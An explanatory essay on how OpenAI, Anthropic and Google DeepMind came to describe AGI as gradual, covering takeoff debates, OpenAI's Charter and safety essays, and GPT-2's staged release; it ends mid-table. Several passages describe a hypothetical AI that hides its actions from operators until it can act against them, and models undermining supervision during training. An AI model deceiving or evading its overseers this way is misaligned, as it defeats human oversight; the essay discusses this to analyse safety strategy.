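# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind came to describe AGI as a gradual process

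## What does it mean to say that AGI will arrive continuously?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though the definition has never quite settled. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, gives roughly that wording in its briefing *AGI*. The briefing also gives a 1997 definition from writing on international security, which covered systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. According to the essay *agi (disambiguation)*, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined and popularised the term in 2002, and Goertzel wanted it to distinguish the work from research on narrow AI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter sets the bar at "most economically valuable work". At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*,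 planned for a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the three best-known companies trying to build AGI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is led by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021; it makes the Claude models and is run by Dario Amodei. Google DeepMind makes Gemini and is run by Demis Hassabis, who founded the original DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Leaders of these companies now mostly describe AGI as continuing progress, though some of them used to describe it as a single moment. OpenAI said in a 2025 safety essay that its own view had changed from "discontinuous" to "continuous".

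Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. It is the process people most often expect to drive a takeoff. The labs want at least some of these developments. OpenAI, for example, lists an automated AI researcher among its three main goals in *Built for broad benefit*, and believes that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff.

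### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that AGI will arrive continuously may mean any of these:

- New systems will fall on the trend that one would extrapolate from past systems.
- Progress will be slow by the calendar.
- AGI is a matter of degree, with no agreed point of arrival.
- The effects on society will come in steps that it can absorb.

None of these entails any of the others, though it is easy to slide from one to the next.

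Forecasters who say AGI will arrive continuously usually mean that progress will stay close to its past trend. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, counts an advance as a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led one to expect. The group measures the jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. By this measure, computer chess jumped a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology; AI Impacts had verified around five, in a search it had not finished. The results depend partly on how the trend is drawn, because a gain that is far above a straight line may fit an exponential curve. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, similarly calls continuity a measure of "surprise" and treats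 speed as a separate matter.

Whether progress is continuous is a separate question from how fast it is. Suppose an ability doubles every four months. It grows 8-fold in one year, 64-fold in two and 512-fold in three. This growth is fast, but it is also smooth. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, and an analyst with the first year's data could forecast the third year correctly. The example is plausible. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that in just a few years AI went from software tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour. Progress can also be slow but discontinuous, as when a field advances little for decades except for occasional jumps when somebody has an unexpected idea.

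The claim that AGI is a matter of degree has little to do with curves. In *AGI is not a milestone*, from May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it should not be obvious when somebody has built it. They argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts, and that businesses and policymakers would have nothing to act on if a company declared that it had built AGI. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard institute with which both are affiliated, they think what matters instead is how AI diffuses over the long term.

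Part of this is clearly right, since a system could meet OpenAI's economic definition without reaching the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and two honest observers could then date AGI years apart. But a vague term does not prove that no threshold is near. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, also wants to retire the term, and she advises anyone who expects a phase change to name the milestone that would trigger it, such as fully automated AI research. Someone could find "AGI" hopelessly vague and still expect an abrupt change at that milestone.

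The remaining question is whether society can absorb the effects. OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening. But OpenAI also expected powerful AI to make progress in the world much faster, which would shorten that time. If a law takes two years to pass and the relevant ability doubles every four months, the law takes effect when systems are 64 times as able as the ones its drafters studied. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that accelerated change would force decisions on a timescale far shorter than institutions are built for, with no time for "slow trial and error".

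Smooth technical progress can also have an abrupt effect on the economy. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gets this result by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI accounts for one ten-thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3 per cent. Although AI's growth is smooth, world output grows by about 3 per cent in the first year, 4 in the second, 11 in the third, 78 in the fourth and 425 in the fifth. A finance ministry that watched only the growth figures would notice little for two years, and would then have perhaps one more before the economy became unrecognisable.

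### The argument before the labs took it up

The discontinuous view goes back to a paragraph that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

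*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that whether AI self-improvement runs away depends on the return an AI gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was warning about superintelligence before any of the labs existed. He called this return k, a letter borrowed from nuclear physics. If k is below 1, each round of improvement produces a smaller gain than the last, and the process dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI raises economic growth gradually, and people have some chance to react. If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, a single system could soon pull away from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky defended this last possibility, called a "hard takeoff" or "foom", in a long online debate with the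 economist Robin Hanson in 2008, which they later collected as a book. Hanson also expected rapid growth, with the world economy doubling in somewhere between a month and a year.

Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but he illustrated k with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran at the University of Chicago in December 1942. The pile's k was 1.0006. Its neutron count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, and those 14 doublings raised it about 16,000-fold. The count rose this slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late. Had the pile reached the same k on its prompt neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. Both curves are smooth. Fermi knew which one the pile would follow because he understood neutrons, and he could not have learned it by extrapolating from his instrument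 readings.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. The effort rises steeply after what he called the crossover, when the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

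The guide's author was not persuaded, and gave an example of how weak such a loop can be. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their day searching, the company's own work speeds up by 0.05 per cent. Google would have to improve almost everything its employees do before the feedback had much effect.

An intelligence explosion could still count as "continuous" in the forecasters' sense, because even a strong feedback loop need not break a trend. AI Impacts points out that each step would be only a little faster than the last, so the explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, although it could look much like one to observers.

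In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote at length, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth to define a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that world output now doubles about every 25 years, which means it grows a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires 19 per cent annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore involves faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Christiano calls it slow because merely very powerful AI comes before incredibly powerful AI and changes the world first.

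Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained that people hear "slow" and assume that takeoff will take more years. He weakly expected it to take fewer, because in a smooth takeoff AI speeds up AI development throughout, while in a sharp one nobody seriously applies AI to that work until near the end. He proposed the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* objects to a related confusion between discontinuous takeoffs and fast but continuous ones. Others went back to measuring takeoff by time. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

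In his reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky granted that smooth precursors will exist but denied that they will have smooth effects. He wrote that there was an almost critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only an hour earlier. He mainly expected world output to grow at its ordinary rate until an AI abruptly ended the world. His favourite evidence was the chimpanzee, which has most of a human's brain machinery but far less than a tenth of a human's effect on the planet. Christiano answered that engineers select for usefulness in the human sense and evolution did not, so usefulness should climb more steadily in machines than it did in apes. The two disagree about how capability converts into consequences, so even perfectly steady progress on a benchmark would not settle the matter.

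### Why safety planners care

If AGI arrives as a jump, researchers cannot first test their safeguards on a similar but weaker system, so they discover what they overlooked only when working with AGI itself. AI Impacts adds that a large discontinuity makes it more plausible that one party will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that a single deployment will carry most of the risk. A planner who expects a jump will want proofs, or at least very strong arguments, that the system is safe before anyone turns it on.

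On the continuous view, developers get warning of problems and can practise fixing them before models become much more capable. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Developers find a jailbreak and patch it in the next version, so their work on each model prepares them for a slightly more capable one. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their plans on a similar assumption, but they set no limit on how fast progress may be in calendar time.

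That qualification matters because two of the four claims are important here for different reasons. Staying on trend makes successive systems similar, so a lesson from one has a fair chance of applying to the next. People also need enough calendar time to learn the lesson. Suppose a flaw takes a year to find, understand and fix. If capability doubles every four months, the frontier system will be 8 times as capable as the one that showed the flaw by the time the fix is ready, however smooth the progress between them. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, by an author at MIRI, argues that being able to predict what comes next doesn't make anyone safer if it is "insane".

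A harder objection would apply even if progress were slow. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators. It does not act against them, because they would catch it. A slightly more capable version can hide everything, and does act against them. The earlier system's consistently good behaviour would have misled the operators about what to expect from the later one. Iteration works only if weaker systems fail where their operators can see it, and none of the four meanings of "continuous" includes that claim about how AI behaves.

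## How did OpenAI describe AGI from 2018 to 2024?

OpenAI published its Charter, a one-page statement of principles, in April 2018. The Next Web covered it on 10 April in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't require AGI to be a single machine or to arrive on a single day, but the rest of the Charter makes AGI sound more like a finish line. OpenAI worried that the late stages of development would become a race with too little time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success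 in the next two years".

This promise works only if AGI is something a project can succeed or fail at building, and if someone can estimate the odds of success in advance. Suppose a rival has a 60 per cent chance of automating just over half of economically valuable work within two years, and a 20 per cent chance of automating four-fifths of it. Whether OpenAI must stop competing depends on what "most" means. If instead several labs are making similar progress a few months apart, each selling a model slightly better than its last, it is hard to say when any of them should stop competing.

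Still, the Charter does not describe a jump to AGI. Two years is a fairly long warning, and OpenAI expected AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI". It also expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. The Charter treats AGI as a recognisable milestone but leaves open whether progress towards it will stay on trend.

The promise remained in OpenAI's stated principles for eight years. Altman published a new set in April 2026. It omits the promise and mentions AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026).

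### What the founders wrote in private

The founders' emails are blunter than the Charter, which many people inside and outside OpenAI had commented on before it was published. The emails became public largely through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

In January 2016 Musk forwarded a message from a critic, who linked to an essay arguing that open-sourcing AI was dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and later its chief scientist, replied that the essay was about a "hard takeoff". If one occurs, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, then publishing everything helps anyone unscrupulous who has enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. His reply is weak evidence that he expected a hard takeoff, since he was summarising someone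 else's argument and began with "if". Seven weeks later he told Musk that reaching human-level AI meant solving several problems rather than one, including unsupervised learning, transfer learning and language.

His July 2017 memo to Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, is much stronger evidence. Sutskever argued that neural networks had always been the right idea and had lacked only the hardware. He thought breakthroughs came from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments, so hardware speed limits what they can discover. He expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a total gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He thought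 finding that algorithm would take another two to four years, which puts the date between 2023 and 2025.

In this memo, AGI arrives on a particular morning, although the hardware trend behind it is smooth. Sutskever had in mind experiments in which AI programs competed in a simulated world. OpenAI was then training programs to play the video game Dota 2 against themselves, and a month before the memo he had called such self-play a "key path to AGI". He expected the programs to keep becoming more intelligent "without bound", because programs of similar ability always challenge each other. OpenAI later quoted from the memo in its own reply to Musk, so there is little doubt that it is genuine.

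Altman had been less committal in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. In a post reproduced in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", because self-improving software would add its own exponential growth to that of human-written programs and computing power. In the same sentence, he said it might instead be so gradual that people barely noticed.

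In September 2026, Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had at first expected a "point in time that everyone agrees that is the AGI", but that things had not "played out like that at all". He said that people have their own definitions and that the term has become "almost this blurry thing".

Brockman's account calls for a little caution because he was recalling what people thought a decade earlier, and OpenAI had already told the same story in its 2025 essay. But he was one of the two people who received the 2017 memo, and his account fits it. He remembered expecting everyone to agree on when AGI had arrived, but he did not say that anyone had expected it to arrive without warning. He also still talks about AGI as a threshold. In the same interview he said that OpenAI's previous model, its new model Astra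 or the one after would cross "most people's AGI threshold", and that "we're into the AGI era now".

### The 2019 "sequence"

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In the announcement, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was producing "a sequence of increasingly powerful AI technologies" (OpenAI, 2019). Taken alone, the phrase sounds like the continuous view, which OpenAI set out at length four years later.

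Brockman was mostly explaining how OpenAI would fund the sequence, which needed a lot of capital for computing power. OpenAI preferred to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" rather than turn itself into a product company. The term "pre-AGI" presupposes a line between those technologies and AGI. He also wrote that every year since 2012 had brought a "step function advance", with examples from vision in 2012, through machine translation and complex board games, to writing text in 2019. A step function is flat and then jumps. If each field jumps in a different year, overall progress may look fairly steady even though the jump in each field surprises the people working in it.

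Brockman then contrasted AGI with existing systems, which needed a lot of manual engineering for each task. He said an AGI would master more fields than any one person could, like a tool with the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach combined.

Earlier that year, when OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, Brockman and Sutskever had asked readers of *The OpenAI Mission* to imagine a single computer system able to do a wide range of work with little human input. They wrote that powerful systems are hard to change once people depend on them, and gave the difficulty of adding security to the internet as an example. They concluded that OpenAI should deal with AGI's safety and policy risks "before it is created". OpenAI was already cautious about releases. Fortune (2019) noted that it had held back the most powerful version of a text generator that February. But the 2019 posts give revenue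 as the reason for selling weaker systems, and none of them treats such sales as a way of making AGI safe.

### Gradual language arrives in 2023

By January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Altman was describing AGI differently. In an interview with the journalist Connie Loizos, excerpted in *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he said that AGI would be "much blurrier, and much more of a gradual transition than people think", and that people would disagree hugely about when to "declare victory". He also argued that releasing products helped safety, saying he would rather put out a weak system and improve it a little at a time than drop "a super powerful AGI in the world all at once".

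ChatGPT surprised both the public and OpenAI, even though it was a modest technical step and OpenAI considered its release gradual. Altman said that its underlying model had been available to developers for about ten months before the launch, and that the improvement over GPT-3, released almost three years earlier, should have been predictable. He could not explain why people were so surprised. Brockman did not foresee the reaction either. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test ChatGPT before its release, and that the staff, who already had GPT-4, could see only the older model's flaws.

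In February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* said, "The first AGI will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence." OpenAI thought progress would likely continue from there, possibly at the previous decade's pace for a long time. If so, the world could become "extremely different" and the risks could be "extraordinary". Because the human level is just another point on the continuum, progress has no particular reason to stop there, and the essay goes on to warn about misaligned superintelligence and dictatorships with a decisive lead in AI.

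In the essay, OpenAI wrote that a slower takeoff is "easier to make safe", but it did not forecast a slow one. It thought an AGI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes "surprisingly quickly", and that even a transition that began slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages". OpenAI therefore thought that AGI projects might need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures.

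The essay also favoured short timelines with a slow takeoff, partly because that combination would leave less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that has built up before anyone knows how to use it well. If researchers discover how to build AGI when the world already has a hundred times the necessary hardware, they could immediately run a hundred copies or try something far larger, whereas with barely enough hardware they would have to wait for more chips. This argument is reasonable, though it also suits a company that wants to move quickly.

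### When would OpenAI stop releasing models?

*Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed what people now call iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI wanted a "tight feedback loop" to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios". Brockman and Sutskever had wanted to deal with the risks before AGI existed because deployed systems are hard to change. Four years later, OpenAI argued that planning in a vacuum is very difficult and that it had to deploy weaker systems to learn what the risks were.

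OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, for example by empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, or accelerating an unsafe race. It didn't say how it would measure such a shift or who would decide that one had happened. The Charter's trigger was crude, but it at least included a probability and a number of years. The essay still cited the Charter's promise to assist rather than race, but didn't explain how anyone would recognise "late-stage" development on a continuum.

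OpenAI also supported independent audits before new releases, and thought that independent review before training and limits on the growth of computing power might become important later. It promised to operate as if the risks were existential.

Releasing models gradually also does not make the underlying progress gradual. By Brockman's account, OpenAI launched GPT-4 about six months after finishing it. During those months, people outside the company were adapting to a system that its staff already regarded as obsolete. If AI began to speed up its own development inside a lab, the lab could keep its public releases gradual for some time while its newest internal model moved further ahead of them.

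### Why the picture changed

OpenAI gave a technical reason in a footnote to the essay. It had come to think that AGI was less likely to emerge as originally pictured, from agents that compete in a simulation and evolve intelligence in ways people can't really observe. It added that almost nobody had predicted so much progress from language models that learn from human writing and preferences. The original picture was roughly the scenario in Sutskever's memo. In the January interview, Altman drew the same contrast but associated the competing agents with DeepMind, though OpenAI had worked on them too.

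This is a decent reason to change one's mind. A language model is useful long before it is an AGI, so a developer can release it at each size and see how people use it. The developer would learn much less along the way from a program that has only competed against other programs in a simulation.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI discovered how much computing power AGI would need. The same footnote described this as a good thing, because it means the world will know who is building AGI. But the dates do not fit very well. OpenAI (2024), in its public account of the dispute with Musk, put the discovery in early 2017, and a few months later Sutskever argued that because hardware was so important, people might wake up one day to AGI. The need for scale seems to have been consistent with either a sudden or a gradual arrival, and the success of language models probably did more to change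 OpenAI's view.

### A deadline, and a scale with no AGI on it

In July 2023, five months after *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to work on controlling superintelligence. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years, by July 2027. OpenAI committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date. It believed that superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

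The announcement fits awkwardly with the idea that developers learn from each model how to handle the next. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, then a standard way of making models behave, relies on people judging a model's answers, and people cannot reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are. OpenAI concluded that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence" and that it needed scientific breakthroughs. A method can therefore stop working even if capabilities improve gradually. In a footnote, OpenAI added that other assumptions might fail too, including the assumption that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. A model that could do so would be close to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that behaves well until it can hide everything.

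The plan was nonetheless gradual. OpenAI would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power and "iteratively align superintelligence". To check the first such system, the team would use AI to help evaluate work that people find hard to judge, and would search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the team's tests detected them. OpenAI thought researchers could study many of these problems on existing models. It wrote that it had chosen to focus on superintelligence rather than AGI to stress "a much higher capability level".

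At Davos in January 2024, Altman called AGI a "surprisingly continuous thing", with each year's model a lot better than the last. VentureBeat described his tone as softer and linked the change to OpenAI's board firing and reinstating him two months earlier. The claim of continuity was already a year old, but Altman also made a newer prediction at Davos, that AGI "will change the world much less than we all think". In December he told an interviewer that AGI would come sooner than most people expected and "matter much less". According to Alex Heath of The Verge, he added that many of the safety concerns do not arise "at the AGI moment", and that a "long continuation" separates AGI from superintelligence. OpenAI had used the continuum in February 2023 to explain why the world might become unrecognisable, whereas Altman was now using it to explain why the world would carry on much as before,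 at least when AGI arrived.

In between, in July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale of progress towards AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the levels:

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions |
| 4 | Innovators | Aid in invention |
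| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organisation |

Executives told staff that OpenAI's systems were at level 1 and close to level 2, at which a system solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools. AGI is not one of the listed levels. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether it was level 4, level 5 or a higher level. Goldman also noted that OpenAI might still jump a level or two and declare AGI, which would have freed it from some of its commercial terms with Microsoft. Axios suspected that OpenAI was replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" is about as hard to define as AGI.

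The scale replaced one threshold with five, but it cannot show whether progress is continuous. It ranks the levels without measuring the distance between them, so a lab could take one year or ten to get from level 2 to level 5. The levels also measure different kinds of things, since reasoning is an ability, while taking actions depends partly on what a developer lets the system do.

### How old is the change?

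The change OpenAI announced in its 2025 essay was at least two years old. By February 2023, the company had described AGI as part of a continuum, said it preferred a slower takeoff, and argued for learning from successive releases. The change happened after the summer of 2019, but it is hard to date more exactly. Altman's explanation of why OpenAI released GPT-3 gradually would date it to 2020, but he gave that explanation in 2023, when he already held the newer view.

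The older view is less well documented. There is good evidence that OpenAI's founders expected a recognisable moment. The Charter depends on one, Sutskever imagines one in his memo and Brockman remembers expecting one. The best evidence that they expected AGI to come as a jump is a single private memo, and even its author thought that the moment was at least six years away and would follow a hardware trend that anyone could plot. OpenAI's main public statements from 2018 and 2019 don't predict a jump, and the Charter assumes that a lab could see AGI coming two years ahead.

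## What did OpenAI's 2025 safety essay argue, and did it describe the past correctly?

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expected the first AGI to be one in a series of increasingly useful systems.

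OpenAI then compared a discontinuous world, where AGI arrives in a sudden jump, with a continuous one. In the discontinuous world, developers can only practise for that jump, by treating weak systems far more cautiously than seems necessary. OpenAI wrote that it had done this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it at first withheld. In the continuous world, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. They see from real use how a model fails and how people misuse it, and society gets time to adapt. OpenAI therefore concluded that in this world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, because people who expected a jump thought it harmed safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn.

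OpenAI gave little evidence for the change of view. It said AI models had grown steadily more useful over the years, but it did not define "continuous" or explain when or why it had changed its mind.

OpenAI's argument also depends on progress being gradual in several senses. If AGI is a matter of degree, there is no AGI moment to practise for. But learning from one system how to make the next one safe requires progress to stay near its trend and enough time between systems. Society can adapt only if the effects come in steps it can absorb. Someone could therefore agree with OpenAI that AGI is one point in a series and still reject everything it inferred from this.

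### How much did OpenAI hedge?

OpenAI hedged a lot. It was wary of assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will give future models the intended goals without much extra work. It called lessons from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. This mattered because OpenAI was then moving to models that reason at length before they answer, which it described as a new paradigm. It also wrote that it might be wrong about how progress would unfold.

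OpenAI left open the possibility of not releasing some models to the public. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI would probably test it in secure settings. It might then give access only to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed but keep the AI itself private. A lab could, for instance, publish a vaccine's design without letting anyone else use the model that designed it. OpenAI added that the best time to act on a risk is before it fully materialises.

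OpenAI did not say in the essay what level of risk would trigger any of this. It referred instead to its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to test models for catastrophic dangers such as help with biological weapons. About six weeks later, it loosened those rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. In the essay, OpenAI's reason for releasing models was to learn how to make them safe. A rival's release does not show OpenAI how to do that, though it may well change how much harm OpenAI's own release would add.

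### Do lessons carry over from one model to the next?

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He told Nolan that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from what it had deployed before (*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, 2025).

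The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He agrees that AGI has no sharp boundary and does not expect AI to go instantly from useless to self-improving. But he expects "phase changes" between models, after which the old safeguards stop working or no longer match the threats. He thinks safeguards may well fail just when failures become much more dangerous, since greater capability can cause both.

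He gives the example of work that AI can do only with a person's help. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and AI needs a minute for each step it can do. When AI can do eight steps, the project takes 128 minutes. With nine it takes 69 minutes, and with all ten it takes 10. Going from eight steps to nine makes the project nearly twice as fast, while going from nine to ten makes it nearly seven times as fast and also removes the last person who might have noticed a mistake.

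OpenAI's own research on GPT-2 included a small test of whether safeguards carry over from one model to another. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) trained detectors to tell GPT-2's writing from human writing, where guessing would be right half the time. GPT-2 came in four sizes. With one common way of generating text, a detector trained on the smallest version's text was right 99 per cent of the time on that version and 97, 91 and 79 per cent of the time on the next three sizes. A detector trained on the largest version's text was right at least 96 per cent of the time on every size.

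The safeguard therefore worked much better on weaker models than on stronger ones. This supports Mowshowitz, because the detector became unreliable even though nothing about GPT-2 changed abruptly from one size to the next. But it also partly supports OpenAI. The detector's accuracy fell by about 3, 6 and then 12 percentage points as the models grew, so someone who had tested only the first three sizes would have had good reason to worry that it would do worse on the fourth. Solaiman and colleagues inferred that text from still larger models would be harder to detect. Researchers could therefore learn from tests on small models that they would need a new detector for larger ones, even though those tests could not give them a reliable one.

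They got this warning because they knew which texts a machine had written. If a model hides its behaviour from its developers, the developers have no known answers to check against.

### Does releasing a model make the next one safer?

Even when lessons carry over to later models, developers don't have to release a model to everyone to learn them. They can give it to outside researchers first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. And if progress is discontinuous, a developer could still learn from a public release how spammers use language models. So whether to deploy a model depends only partly on whether progress is continuous.

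Releasing a model also has effects beyond what its developer learns. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a huge increase in the use of AI and in spending on it, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. Rivals can also copy a released model's abilities, and if one lab routinely releases its models right away, others feel pressure to do the same. These effects can outweigh the benefit of what the developer learns. If a release saves a safety team three months of work but brings the next system forward by six months, the team ends up three months further behind.

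Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI's risks, told Nolan that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. Mowshowitz is more sympathetic. He supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, as long as developers use it "in part to figure out when to stop". He would also let developers move faster when they keep control of a model, because they can withdraw it if something goes wrong, which they cannot do once people have downloaded it.

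### A manageable path to an unrecognisable world

OpenAI also predicted that the world after AGI would probably be more different from today's world than today's world is from the 1500s. It expected AGI's transformative impact to start within a few years. MIRI's response to the essay called this "doublespeak", because OpenAI seemed to be promising a gradual, manageable transition that would also transform the world within a few years.

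The author tried two meanings of "continuous" and found that neither fitted. The first was progress that follows past trends, which would not bring so much change so soon without some new process, such as recursive self-improvement. The second was slow progress, which could not fit centuries of change into a few years. The author suspected that OpenAI needed to have changed its mind about something because it was making decisions it would previously have condemned.

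This criticism is partly unfair. OpenAI wrote that the transformation would start within a few years, but did not say how long it would last. Smooth progress can also be fast, so the two predictions don't contradict each other. But even if the transformation took 20 years, the world would on average change more than 20 times as fast as it has since the 1500s. OpenAI didn't say how much time it expected developers to have between one system and the next.

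The author also complained that the 2025 essay left out OpenAI's 2023 warning that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. As evidence for methods that scale, the essay cited research on AI-written critiques, which help people notice flaws in a model's work. That research dates from June 2022, a year before the warning. The essay and the warning don't quite contradict each other, since the 2023 plan relied on AI to help people evaluate other AI. Still, someone who read only the 2025 essay would not learn that OpenAI had expected its standard methods to fail.

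OpenAI admitted that the idea of using more intelligent AI to align superintelligence is "not yet proven". The MIRI author thinks a company with an unproven plan should stop until it can show that the plan is safe. An AI capable enough to solve alignment might already be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows which threshold comes first. OpenAI answers that theory cannot predict every problem, so researchers have to test real systems. That is a good reason to run experiments whose failures people can survive and correct, but not one that might kill everyone. The MIRI author points out that tobacco companies also used scientific uncertainty as a reason to carry on.

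### What OpenAI did with GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could produce a coherent page or more, though usually not on the first try. About half of its samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

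OpenAI published only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It did not mention the possibility of AGI arriving suddenly. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

In May OpenAI announced that it would release the larger versions one by one, a plan it called staged release. It hadn't said this in February. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. OpenAI first put the three smaller versions at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but corrected these figures during the year.

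| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What else OpenAI published or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples from all four sizes and a simple detector; partners got access to the larger versions |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release and a model-sharing agreement |
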